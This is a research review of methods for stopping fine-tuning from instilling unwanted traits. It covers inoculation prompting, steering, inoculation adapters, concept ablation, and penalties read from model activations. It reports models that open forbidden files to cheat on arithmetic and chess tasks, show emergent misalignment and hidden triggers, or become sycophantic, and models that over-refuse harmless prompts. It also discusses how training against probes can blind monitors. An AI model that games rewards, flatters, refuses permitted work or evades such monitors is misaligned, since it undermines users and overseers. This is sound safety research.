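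Some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from others. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. General biology left in the shared parameters may be enough to support the dangerous use, but putting it in the region to be deleted would take it away from everyone. The 38% penalty on medicine and neighbouring subjects in the Wikipedia model shows how large that loss can be. Roland and colleagues and Anthropic both treat this overlap as a limit on any method of this kind, including filtering.

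A region can also learn useful skills unrelated to its label. In GRAFT, honest attempts update both adapters, so deleting the FORGET adapter can remove part of what the model learned about the intended task. In four variants of other coding tasks, the FORGET adapter had learned no extra cheating that carried over, but deleting it still lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

Finally, many of the tests of absorption removed labels at random, which leaves labelled examples of every kind. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as text with unusual wording or in another language, and features learned from the labelled examples may not respond to those. Ward and colleagues did give the monitors in their reinforcement-learning experiments systematic blind spots, but simple ones. They did not test a language model as the monitor, although developers would probably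 use one in practice.

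## Steering what fine-tuning teaches

Gradient routing needs labels that separate the data that teaches an unwanted capability from the rest. In fine-tuning, the same example often teaches both a useful skill and a harmful trait, so no label can separate them. Several methods instead alter the model or its input during fine-tuning and undo the alteration afterwards, so that training updates do less to build the harmful trait. How well these methods can work depends partly on what fine-tuning does to the model's existing circuits.

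### How much fine-tuning rebuilds

Early studies found that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model has already learned. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on artificial tasks usually put a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that further training could quickly bring those abilities back. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuned models kept track of objects in a text with largely the same circuit as before, but that the circuit worked better. The same year, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text and found that it still had the components that produce such text but had learned to bypass them.

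A bigger change to the training objective can rebuild more of a model's circuits. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter models that developers had converted from predicting the next token to filling in hidden tokens. A converted model can use text on both sides of a gap and fills in an answer over several steps. For each task, they chose 500 problems that both the original and converted models solved, and kept the 1,000 connections in each model with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

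They report how much the two sets of connections overlap and the average layer of the important components. The counts below are calculated from their overlap scores.

| Task | Qwen2.5 to Dream: shared connections | Average layer | LLaMA-2 to DiffuLLaMA: shared connections | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (IOI) | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
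| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

A model can solve the top two tasks from the preceding text alone, and Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserved the circuits for those tasks or changed them modestly. On the other two tasks, which depend on the whole sequence, the computation moved about ten layers earlier. This distinction is clearer in the layers than in the connections. Most of the top connections changed even on IOI, and Dream shares more connections with Qwen on missing phrases than on IOI. The conversion changed the objective, the data and the direction of attention at the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them moved the circuits.

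### Narrow bad data, broad bad behaviour

If fine-tuning can easily strengthen something already in the model, a small dataset may have wide effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and on harmless forms of cheating on tasks. It also occurs when models are trained on unpopular tastes, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder.

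*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reviews several explanations for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning may partly erase earlier safety training. There is evidence that a generally harmful character is easier to learn than a narrow habit, because it takes a smaller change to the parameters. Work on GPT-4o found that a few sparse-autoencoder features were enough to causally account for the behaviour, which suggests that the bad data strengthened features the model already had.

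Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a defence that works even when the company doesn't know what is wrong with the data. Most of the methods below were designed for this problem or tested on it.

### Why supplying a trait can stop a model learning it

| Method | During fine-tuning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Add the trait's direction to the activations | Stop adding it |
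| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction to show the trait | Leave the instruction out |
| Inoculation adapters | Attach frozen weights that produce the trait | Detach them |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Remove the trait's directions from the activations | Stop removing them |

Temporarily inducing an unwanted trait in a model during training can limit how much of that trait it learns permanently. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's behavior and the training data. If a temporary intervention already produces the trait, little of that gap remains, so the gradient does little to build the trait into the permanent weights.

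Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe this as explaining the trait away. They build on evidence that prompts and steering vectors both shift the log-odds of a trait, log(p / (1 − p)), by amounts that roughly add up. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −3 for a malicious tone, a probability of 5%, and the data call for +2, or 88%. If a prompt or vector supplies s, the weights have to learn only 5 − s. Once the developer removes the support, the log-odds are

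−3 + (5 − s) = 2 − s

| Supplied during training, s | Learned by the weights | Probability of the trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 7 | −2 | 0.7% |

The model therefore still learns much of the trait if the support is weak, and is trained against the trait if the support is too strong. The calculation also assumes that what the weights learn has the same effect with or without the support. This assumption is the weak point of inoculation prompting.

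Concept ablation removes a direction, so changes along it can't reduce the loss and the gradient doesn't drive them. But the data still show the trait and the loss is still high, so training may produce the trait in another way.

### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice or flattery. To find one, researchers ask a model the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one. They keep the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect, average the activations over each set of answers, and subtract:

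e = mean(h_evil) − mean(h_helpful)

They add the vector at one layer only during fine-tuning, h ← h + αe, where α sets the strength. Developers more often use such vectors on a finished model, subtracting them to suppress the trait.

Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with α = 5. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one field, such as law or programming. They then used another language model to judge its replies to general questions and to new questions from the same field. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

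| Defence | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Preventative steering | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 51.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 18.1% | 1.9% | 53.2% |
| 5% extra safe examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 0.3% | 52.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the effect of steering on general questions is large and appeared on all four datasets. With legal data, steering also stopped most of the bad legal advice. This is a drawback because the bad advice stands in for whatever narrow behaviour a customer is trying to teach, which a good defence would leave alone. The method did better on harmless tasks. The model learned to answer questions in Faroese with 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.6% without steering.

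Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Without steering, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With an evil vector at α = 1, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and at α = 5 it fell to 38.3%, averaged over three seeds. The vector probably made the model's own answers worse, leaving fewer good ones to learn from. With inoculation prompting instead, accuracy reached 91.0%.

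The last row of the table shows a simpler method that may work as well. The researchers measured the loss on harmless instructions and answers under an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones. They then added to the training data the examples whose loss was highest under the misaligned models relative to the aligned one, leaving out refusals. This method requires training misaligned models first, but it preserved performance on the narrow task, and a similar mixture did no harm in reinforcement learning.

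### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed removing the unwanted concept from the activations. They compare a model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and look for the main directions in which these differ. A person or another model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept. Fine-tuning then starts again, with those directions projected out at selected layers:

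h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. If h = (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), then QQᵀh = (3, 0), and the model continues with h − QQᵀh = (0, 4). The projection also applies in the backward pass, so earlier layers receive no gradient along the removed directions.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others in nine settings, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each setting, the data taught one trait to keep, such as answering in French, and one to suppress, such as giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. Both traits could spread beyond the training task, so a method could not do well merely by limiting how far the model generalised.

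On average, concept ablation was worse than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the other. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in the three settings where a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait. But the researchers departed from the original procedure by taking the directions from a model trained on separate examples of that trait, and they were comparing concept ablation with a method of their own. Neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Bhalla and colleagues tested concept ablation, so there is less independent evidence about it than about steering or prompting.

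### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes only the training text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model almost never used Spanish without that instruction. It still often wrote in capitals, as intended, but less than a model trained without the instruction. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the method did not reduce the use of capitals.

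The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it could learn to write insecure code, cheat on tasks or express unpopular tastes with far less harmful behaviour elsewhere. It still showed the habit it was trained on when the instruction was removed.

The wording of the instruction matters, as the log-odds account predicts. On the insecure code, an instruction that described the flaws worked, but a similar one that left them out and a meaningless string did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A name linked to capital letters in the same way worked less well. In a separate paper of the same name, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that bring out the behaviour more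 strongly before fine-tuning tend to suppress it better afterwards.

Results vary between models. On legal data, the prompt reduced harmful answers by only about a third in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Kaczér and colleagues report that it was effective in the 32-billion-parameter version.

An inoculated model may still have the trait in a form that tests with ordinary prompts would miss. During training, the instruction and the trait always occur together, so the model can learn to show the trait only when it sees something like the instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt in form could bring back the bad behaviour, even when their meaning was harmless or opposite. Given the exact inoculation prompt, an inoculated model could behave worse than one that had never been inoculated.

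Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that training with *any* fixed prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, including traits the developer wants to keep. Some apparent suppression would then just reflect the difference between training and test prompts. This can't explain all of the suppression, since irrelevant prompts failed to reduce misalignment in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but it is a good reason to include an irrelevant prompt as a control every time.

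### Inoculation adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The usual kind, a LoRA, changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Riché and colleagues use two of them:

1. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. They freeze it, leave it attached, and train a new task adapter on the mixed data.
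3. They discard the first adapter and deploy the model with only the second.

GRAFT also deletes one of its two adapters, but it trains both together. Here the unwanted adapter is finished before the main training starts.

An inoculation adapter helps when no prompt can produce the trait. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 answers in French, all written in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to learn the cipher, and the quality of its decoded French rose from near 0 after 5,000 examples to above 0.20 (out of 1) after 50,000. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French, though it had never seen a plain French word in this training, and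 it did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to keep the model from learning the cipher, because the model can't follow an instruction to use it.

Across all nine settings, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompting or steering did. Two variants add learned gates that vary how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each token. They kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed less of the unwanted ones. The confidence intervals are wide, so it is unclear how much better these adapters are than steering or prompting.

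Control adapters help show why the method works. One with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect. One trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, which suggests that the model had tied part of what it learned to the adapter's presence, as Riché and Warncke argue happens with prompts. The right adapter suppressed the unwanted trait much better than either control.

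Once the adapter is removed, a user can't activate it with a prompt. In three settings where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, the researchers tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. They found no new triggers in models trained with the basic adapter, and some weaker ones in models trained with the gated variants. In two of these settings, they also had another language model search for triggers by holding 20 conversations with each of several models. With the prompts it found, models trained with the basic adapter did no worse than the original model. The search may have missed other triggers, and Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence.

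### Four methods on the same poisoned data

*Anatomy of Post-Training*, from June 2026, gives the most direct comparison in a pipeline close to a developer's normal one. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages, first on example answers, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In about 5% of the data at each stage, they planted one of five traits: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, or mentioning goblins in explanations. This was enough to change the model's behaviour. In the goblin experiment, half of the model's answers to benchmark questions mentioned goblins.

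They then repeated the preference training with one of four defences:

- an inoculation prompt;
- steering towards the trait;
- filtering out the tokens that express the trait;
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward.

All four methods reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts for different traits. Filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words. No method was consistently best, and the study did not test concept ablation or inoculation adapters.

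The planted traits were also easier to suppress than natural ones. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the poisoned preference pairs and the examples that defined each trait's direction, so the directions used for steering and reward correction matched the planted traits unusually closely. Results were more mixed when the researchers tested the methods on flaws they had found in Dolci, a real preference dataset.

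Training on Dolci made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters comply with more harmful requests. The researchers could not get consistent improvements from inoculation prompting, so they left it out of the reported results. Correcting the reward worked most consistently. The original form of steering backfired. It pushed against refusal on the preferred answers so that the weights would have to learn more refusal, but after training, the refusal direction had less influence on the model, probably because the weights had changed in a way that bypassed the intervention. Supplying refusal on the rejected answers worked better, so that the data would train the model less strongly not to refuse.

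Related traits were hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold text, emoji or tables, the other kinds of formatting usually changed too. They also tried to reduce four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in answers about physics, but only the reduction in invented links to sensitive resources was statistically reliable. These results suggest that a developer can supply some traits without changing anything else, as in the log-odds calculation, but not traits that share features with many others.

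### Why some traits spread in reinforcement learning

Most of the tests above used fixed training answers, but in reinforcement learning an inoculation prompt also changes what the model tries. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to cheat in a company's production training environments and then became misaligned more broadly. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though they still learned to cheat. But permission can make a model try cheating more often. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) avoid this by generating answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, then training on those answers under a prompt that encourages it.

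Each of these methods deals with a trait that someone has already named. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

Training in more environments can favour general strategies because tricks specific to one environment are rewarded less often. Suppose a model has 1,000 successful attempts to learn from. If they all come from one environment, training can reinforce a local trick as often as a general strategy, up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, training can reinforce each local trick only about 10 times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. Chan and colleagues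 saw something similar in supervised training, where models tended to use the context rather than memorise labels when each character appeared less often.

Developers often add variety to training environments so that a model won't rely on narrow tricks. If the prediction is right, the same variety could strengthen a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. A direct test would hold compute fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure reward-seeking in environments not used in training.

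## Training on signals read from inside the model

In reinforcement learning, a grader usually checks only the result. If one attempt works out an answer and another copies it from a file, both get full reward, so nothing in training favours the first. One defence that Bhalla and colleagues tested was to subtract a score for an unwanted trait from the reward. In the same way, a developer can try to correct this problem by reading a concept from the model's activations and building that reading into the training objective.

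Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, present a general version of this idea, which they call Mechanistic Shaping. They work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the results. The company rents its interpretability tools to other AI developers and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

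### What a model may express and what it may rely on

Suppose a company trains a model to screen résumés. An expression rule limits what appears in the model's output or activations, such as a rule that written assessments never mention an applicant's gender. A reliance rule limits what the model bases its decision on, so the score should stay the same if only the applicant's gender changes. The model could satisfy that expression rule and still give women lower scores, and it could satisfy the reliance rule while representing gender internally.

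Some tasks require a model to rely on a concept without expressing it. For example, to refuse a request for harmful instructions, a model has to recognise the harm and act on that recognition, but should not write anything harmful.

Another model can often check what a model expresses by reading its output. It is harder to judge from outside what the model relies on. For example, a reader can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the model's score depends on gender.

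Fel and colleagues write both kinds of rule in the same form. Let R(θ) be the ordinary training objective and ω(θ) a measure of how badly the model breaks the rule:

minimise R(θ), subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε

In practice, they add the measure to the loss:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ ω(θ)

Here ε is the largest violation the developer will tolerate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No particular λ guarantees that the violation stays below ε. The penalty on syntactic attention in BERT had the same form but applied to attention weights instead of a concept's direction.

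### A penalty on reliance

To measure reliance, the researchers split the model at one layer. Let z be the activation there, s(z) the score that the rest of the model computes from it, and v a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept. The simplest of their penalties is

ω = average of (∇s(z) · v)²

The gradient ∇s(z) gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of z. Its dot product with v is therefore how much the score changes per unit of movement along the concept's direction.

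For a linear readout, s(z) = w · z, the gradient is w for every input. If w = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) is a gender direction, then w · v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the penalty is 4. Suppose two résumés differ only in gender, and the difference moves the activation by 2v, from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6). The first résumé then scores 7 and the second scores 11.

Gradient descent on the penalty changes w along v. With no other pressure on the readout, w would end up at

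w − (w · v) v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The penalty is now zero, and both résumés score 1.8. Their activations still differ, so a probe could read the applicant's gender from them. Other changes to the activation along v don't affect the score either, so a relevant qualification that lay partly in that direction would count for less.

In a nonlinear model, the gradient describes only small changes around each activation. Fel and colleagues therefore test several other penalties. One swaps in another example's position along v and penalises the change in the score. Another, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient term by z · v, the example's own position along v.

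### Which direction to penalise

The usual estimate of v is the difference between the mean activations on examples with and without the concept, as for the persona vectors in the previous section, scaled to length 1. The two sets of examples should otherwise be alike.

A linear probe also has a direction, but it is trained to detect the concept, so its direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and unrelated noise adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise, so the probe points along (1, −1). A readout of w = (1, 1) has no component in that direction, so a penalty based on the probe would not affect it, even though the readout's score rises by 1 whenever the concept is present. The difference of means points along (1, 0), where the readout does have a component,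 so a penalty on that direction would reduce the dependence.

The choice affected accuracy in the tests on bird images described below. In a model with frozen lower layers, penalising the difference of means gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest group of images, while penalising a probe's direction gave about 80%.

### Turning a probe into a reward

For expression rules, the researchers apply a probe or a difference-of-means direction to the text that the model generates and subtract the resulting score from the reward. In their experiment on cheating, they take the highest score s at any token in an attempt and standardise it within a group of 32 attempts. At full strength, the new reward is

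r′ = r − 0.4s

If the original grader gives two attempts a reward of 1 each, but their scores are 1.5 and −0.5, their new rewards are 0.4 and 1.2. Training therefore favours the second attempt.

How training uses the probe's score affects what it can change. If the score is only a number in the reward, training makes low-scoring text more likely. If gradients also pass through the score, training can directly change the activations that the probe reads, even when the text stays the same. With those gradients blocked, the activations still shift as the model learns. A third option is to run the generated text through a frozen model and compute the score from that model's activations.

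Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, an earlier Goodfire study, used the frozen version to reduce false statements by Gemma 3 12B:

1. Two probes find factual claims in Gemma's answers and flag those that are probably false.
2. Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim.
3. Two more probes, running on a frozen copy of the original model, score the retraction or correction. A judge's ratings of legibility and relevance multiply this score to give the reward.

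The probes were trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web searches. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while people use the model. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce false claims just by saying less. However, Gemini also graded the results, so any consistent errors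 it made could have affected both the rewards and the evaluation.

### Birds, backgrounds and chest drains

The clearest test of a reliance penalty uses a vision model, DINOv2. Fel and colleagues trained it to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so the model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. In the test set, each of 256 birds appeared on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

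Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. With reliance penalties on the last layer and the whole model free to change, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three seeds. The two possible rules disagree on half of the test images, so this is good evidence that the penalties changed which rule the model learned.

However, the penalties used information that ordinary training lacked. The researchers estimated the background direction from 128 extra images (64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds) and recalculated it every 100 steps. Methods that erase the background from the activations are a better baseline than ordinary training. These methods did about as well as the penalties when the layers below the penalty were frozen. The penalties did better when applied at a middle layer of a fully trainable model, reaching 85.9–93.8%.

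A second experiment dealt with a shortcut in medical images. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% on balanced data. A language model then picked out sparse-autoencoder features that looked like irrelevant cues. Training with penalties based on those features matched or exceeded the balanced-data result.

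This suggests that a developer may not have to name every shortcut in advance. But each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The procedure also depended indirectly on labels for the drains. The researchers used these labels to balance the images that the language model's features then sorted, and to choose the settings that worked best on a validation set.

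### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The reliance penalty is more useful when nobody can find the training examples responsible for a trait. Preference training with DPO makes the language model OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon an answer when a user says it is wrong. Yet a language-model judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training answers, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

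OLMo's sycophancy may come from differences between the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B wrote most of the preferred answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote most of the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, so training OLMo to favour its answers may make OLMo more sycophantic even when no individual answer shows the trait.

Fel and colleagues penalised the influence of a sycophancy direction on DPO's preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer. With the gradient × input penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its pre-DPO level, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's improvement on six benchmarks. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and subtracting a trait score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall. Preventative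 steering worked moderately well, but some of the other penalties on the direction's influence failed.

The gradient × input penalty also worked in OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but the measure of sycophancy only counts how often a model changes its answer after a challenge, so a model that rejected valid corrections would also look less sycophantic.

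### Cheating at arithmetic and chess

To test expression rules, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on a game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a hidden target. The prompt gave a range for the target and included an instruction not to open a file containing the target. Solving the game on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and solving it on the second earned 0.9. The model could earn full reward by opening the file, or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

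With the ordinary reward, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of runs to opening it in 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a score along a random direction made no difference. Removing runs in which the model cheated from training worked with only one of three seeds. Every version that used a meaningful internal score nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96–98% of problems without opening the file.

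The researchers then tested the same models on 512 chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on the arithmetic game | Opened the chess file | Solved without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Score from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Score from a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

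The penalty's effect therefore extended beyond one file in one game. But both forms of cheating involve opening a forbidden file, so the result is weak evidence about less similar kinds of cheating. The comparison also left out an obvious baseline, a direct deduction for opening the file, which a simple script could apply. Internal scores would be more valuable for cheating that a script cannot detect. The "honest" solutions also may not reflect better arithmetic, since the model could rely on the target's fixed position in the range.

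### Harmful answers and unnecessary refusals

In the harmfulness experiment, the whole reward came from an internal score, and a separate term discouraged the model from changing too much. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the safe prompts are harmless requests that can look dangerous. The researchers used one set of safe prompts to choose checkpoints and kept another set for testing.

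| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Safe prompts answered, separate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| DPO | 0.25 | 92% | 91% |
| Penalty with gradients through a probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |

The reward from a frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers, but made the model refuse a third of the safe prompts in the separate set. Each chosen checkpoint had to answer at least 80% of the first set, and this one only just qualified. The side effect was smaller in a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behaviour had been weakened beforehand. Its harmfulness also fell to 0.01, and it answered 81% of the separate safe prompts, down from 89%.

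These results come from one seed per setting. With longer training, the models began producing long moralising passages or repeated refusals that scored well but were not useful.

### The objection to training on a monitor

Developers also use probes to detect bad behaviour in finished models. Training against a probe may improve its reading without removing the behaviour, and leave the developer with a monitor that no longer works. A LessWrong post, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, argues more generally that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Booth reports that some researchers regard this kind of training as taboo.

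Losing such monitors could be serious. Anthropic's interpretability team is giving more attention to monitors that read activations, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Goodfire has itself built such monitors. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes that detect cheating as it happens.

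Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges the tension between using interpretability techniques for training and using them for testing, and suggests one possible solution, which is to use a different set for each. The testing set would remain an independent check only if training against the other set did not also damage it.

Fel and colleagues give some evidence of how much damage to expect. They tested each original probe after training, then fitted a new linear probe to the trained model. On both measures below, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

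| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe after | New probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Cheating, gradients through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating, other versions | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe sometimes stopped working, but in most settings a refitted linear probe recovered the concept. In the bird experiment, though, with some of the most accurate penalties, neither the original probe nor a more flexible new one could read the background at the last layer. Most of the damage came from letting gradients pass through the score. When the harmfulness probe supplied only a reward, its own score stayed at 0.84–0.86. In the arithmetic game, letting gradients through did not suppress cheating any better, so there was little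 reason to accept the damage.

These results weaken the claim that training on an internal signal must destroy it, but the danger remains. To refit a probe, a developer needs labelled examples of the behaviour and a reason to suspect that the old probe has failed. The researchers had examples because they chose the behaviours in advance. They also tested the cheating probes on the original model's attempts, and the harmfulness probes on answers from an existing dataset. Such tests show whether a trained model still represents familiar misconduct, but not whether a probe would detect a new kind that appeared during training.

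Fel and colleagues argue that ordinary training can also make models harder to monitor, for instance when developers repeatedly adjust rewards after noticing cheating. They therefore favour measuring what training on internal signals does over avoiding it. That is a good argument for doing the research, but a developer deciding whether to use the method in a product would still need a check that played no part in training.

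### Far from the frontier

The largest model Fel and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and they trained one that large only in the sycophancy study. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, they trained models with 7 to 9 billion. Booth estimates that the tested models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to read, but the experiments do not show that this holds for frontier models.

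The amount of training matters as well as the size of the model. Fel and colleagues found that longer training can degrade the original probe even when a frozen model supplies the score. They leave open whether their mostly favourable monitoring results would hold in frontier models and training runs.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University who commented on a draft of the paper, told Booth that the method could be a breakthrough, and that its practical use would depend partly on whether the improvements justify the effort people must spend identifying and interpreting the internal patterns. A frontier developer would have to do this for many behaviours at once, and check that a penalty on one did not disturb the others.
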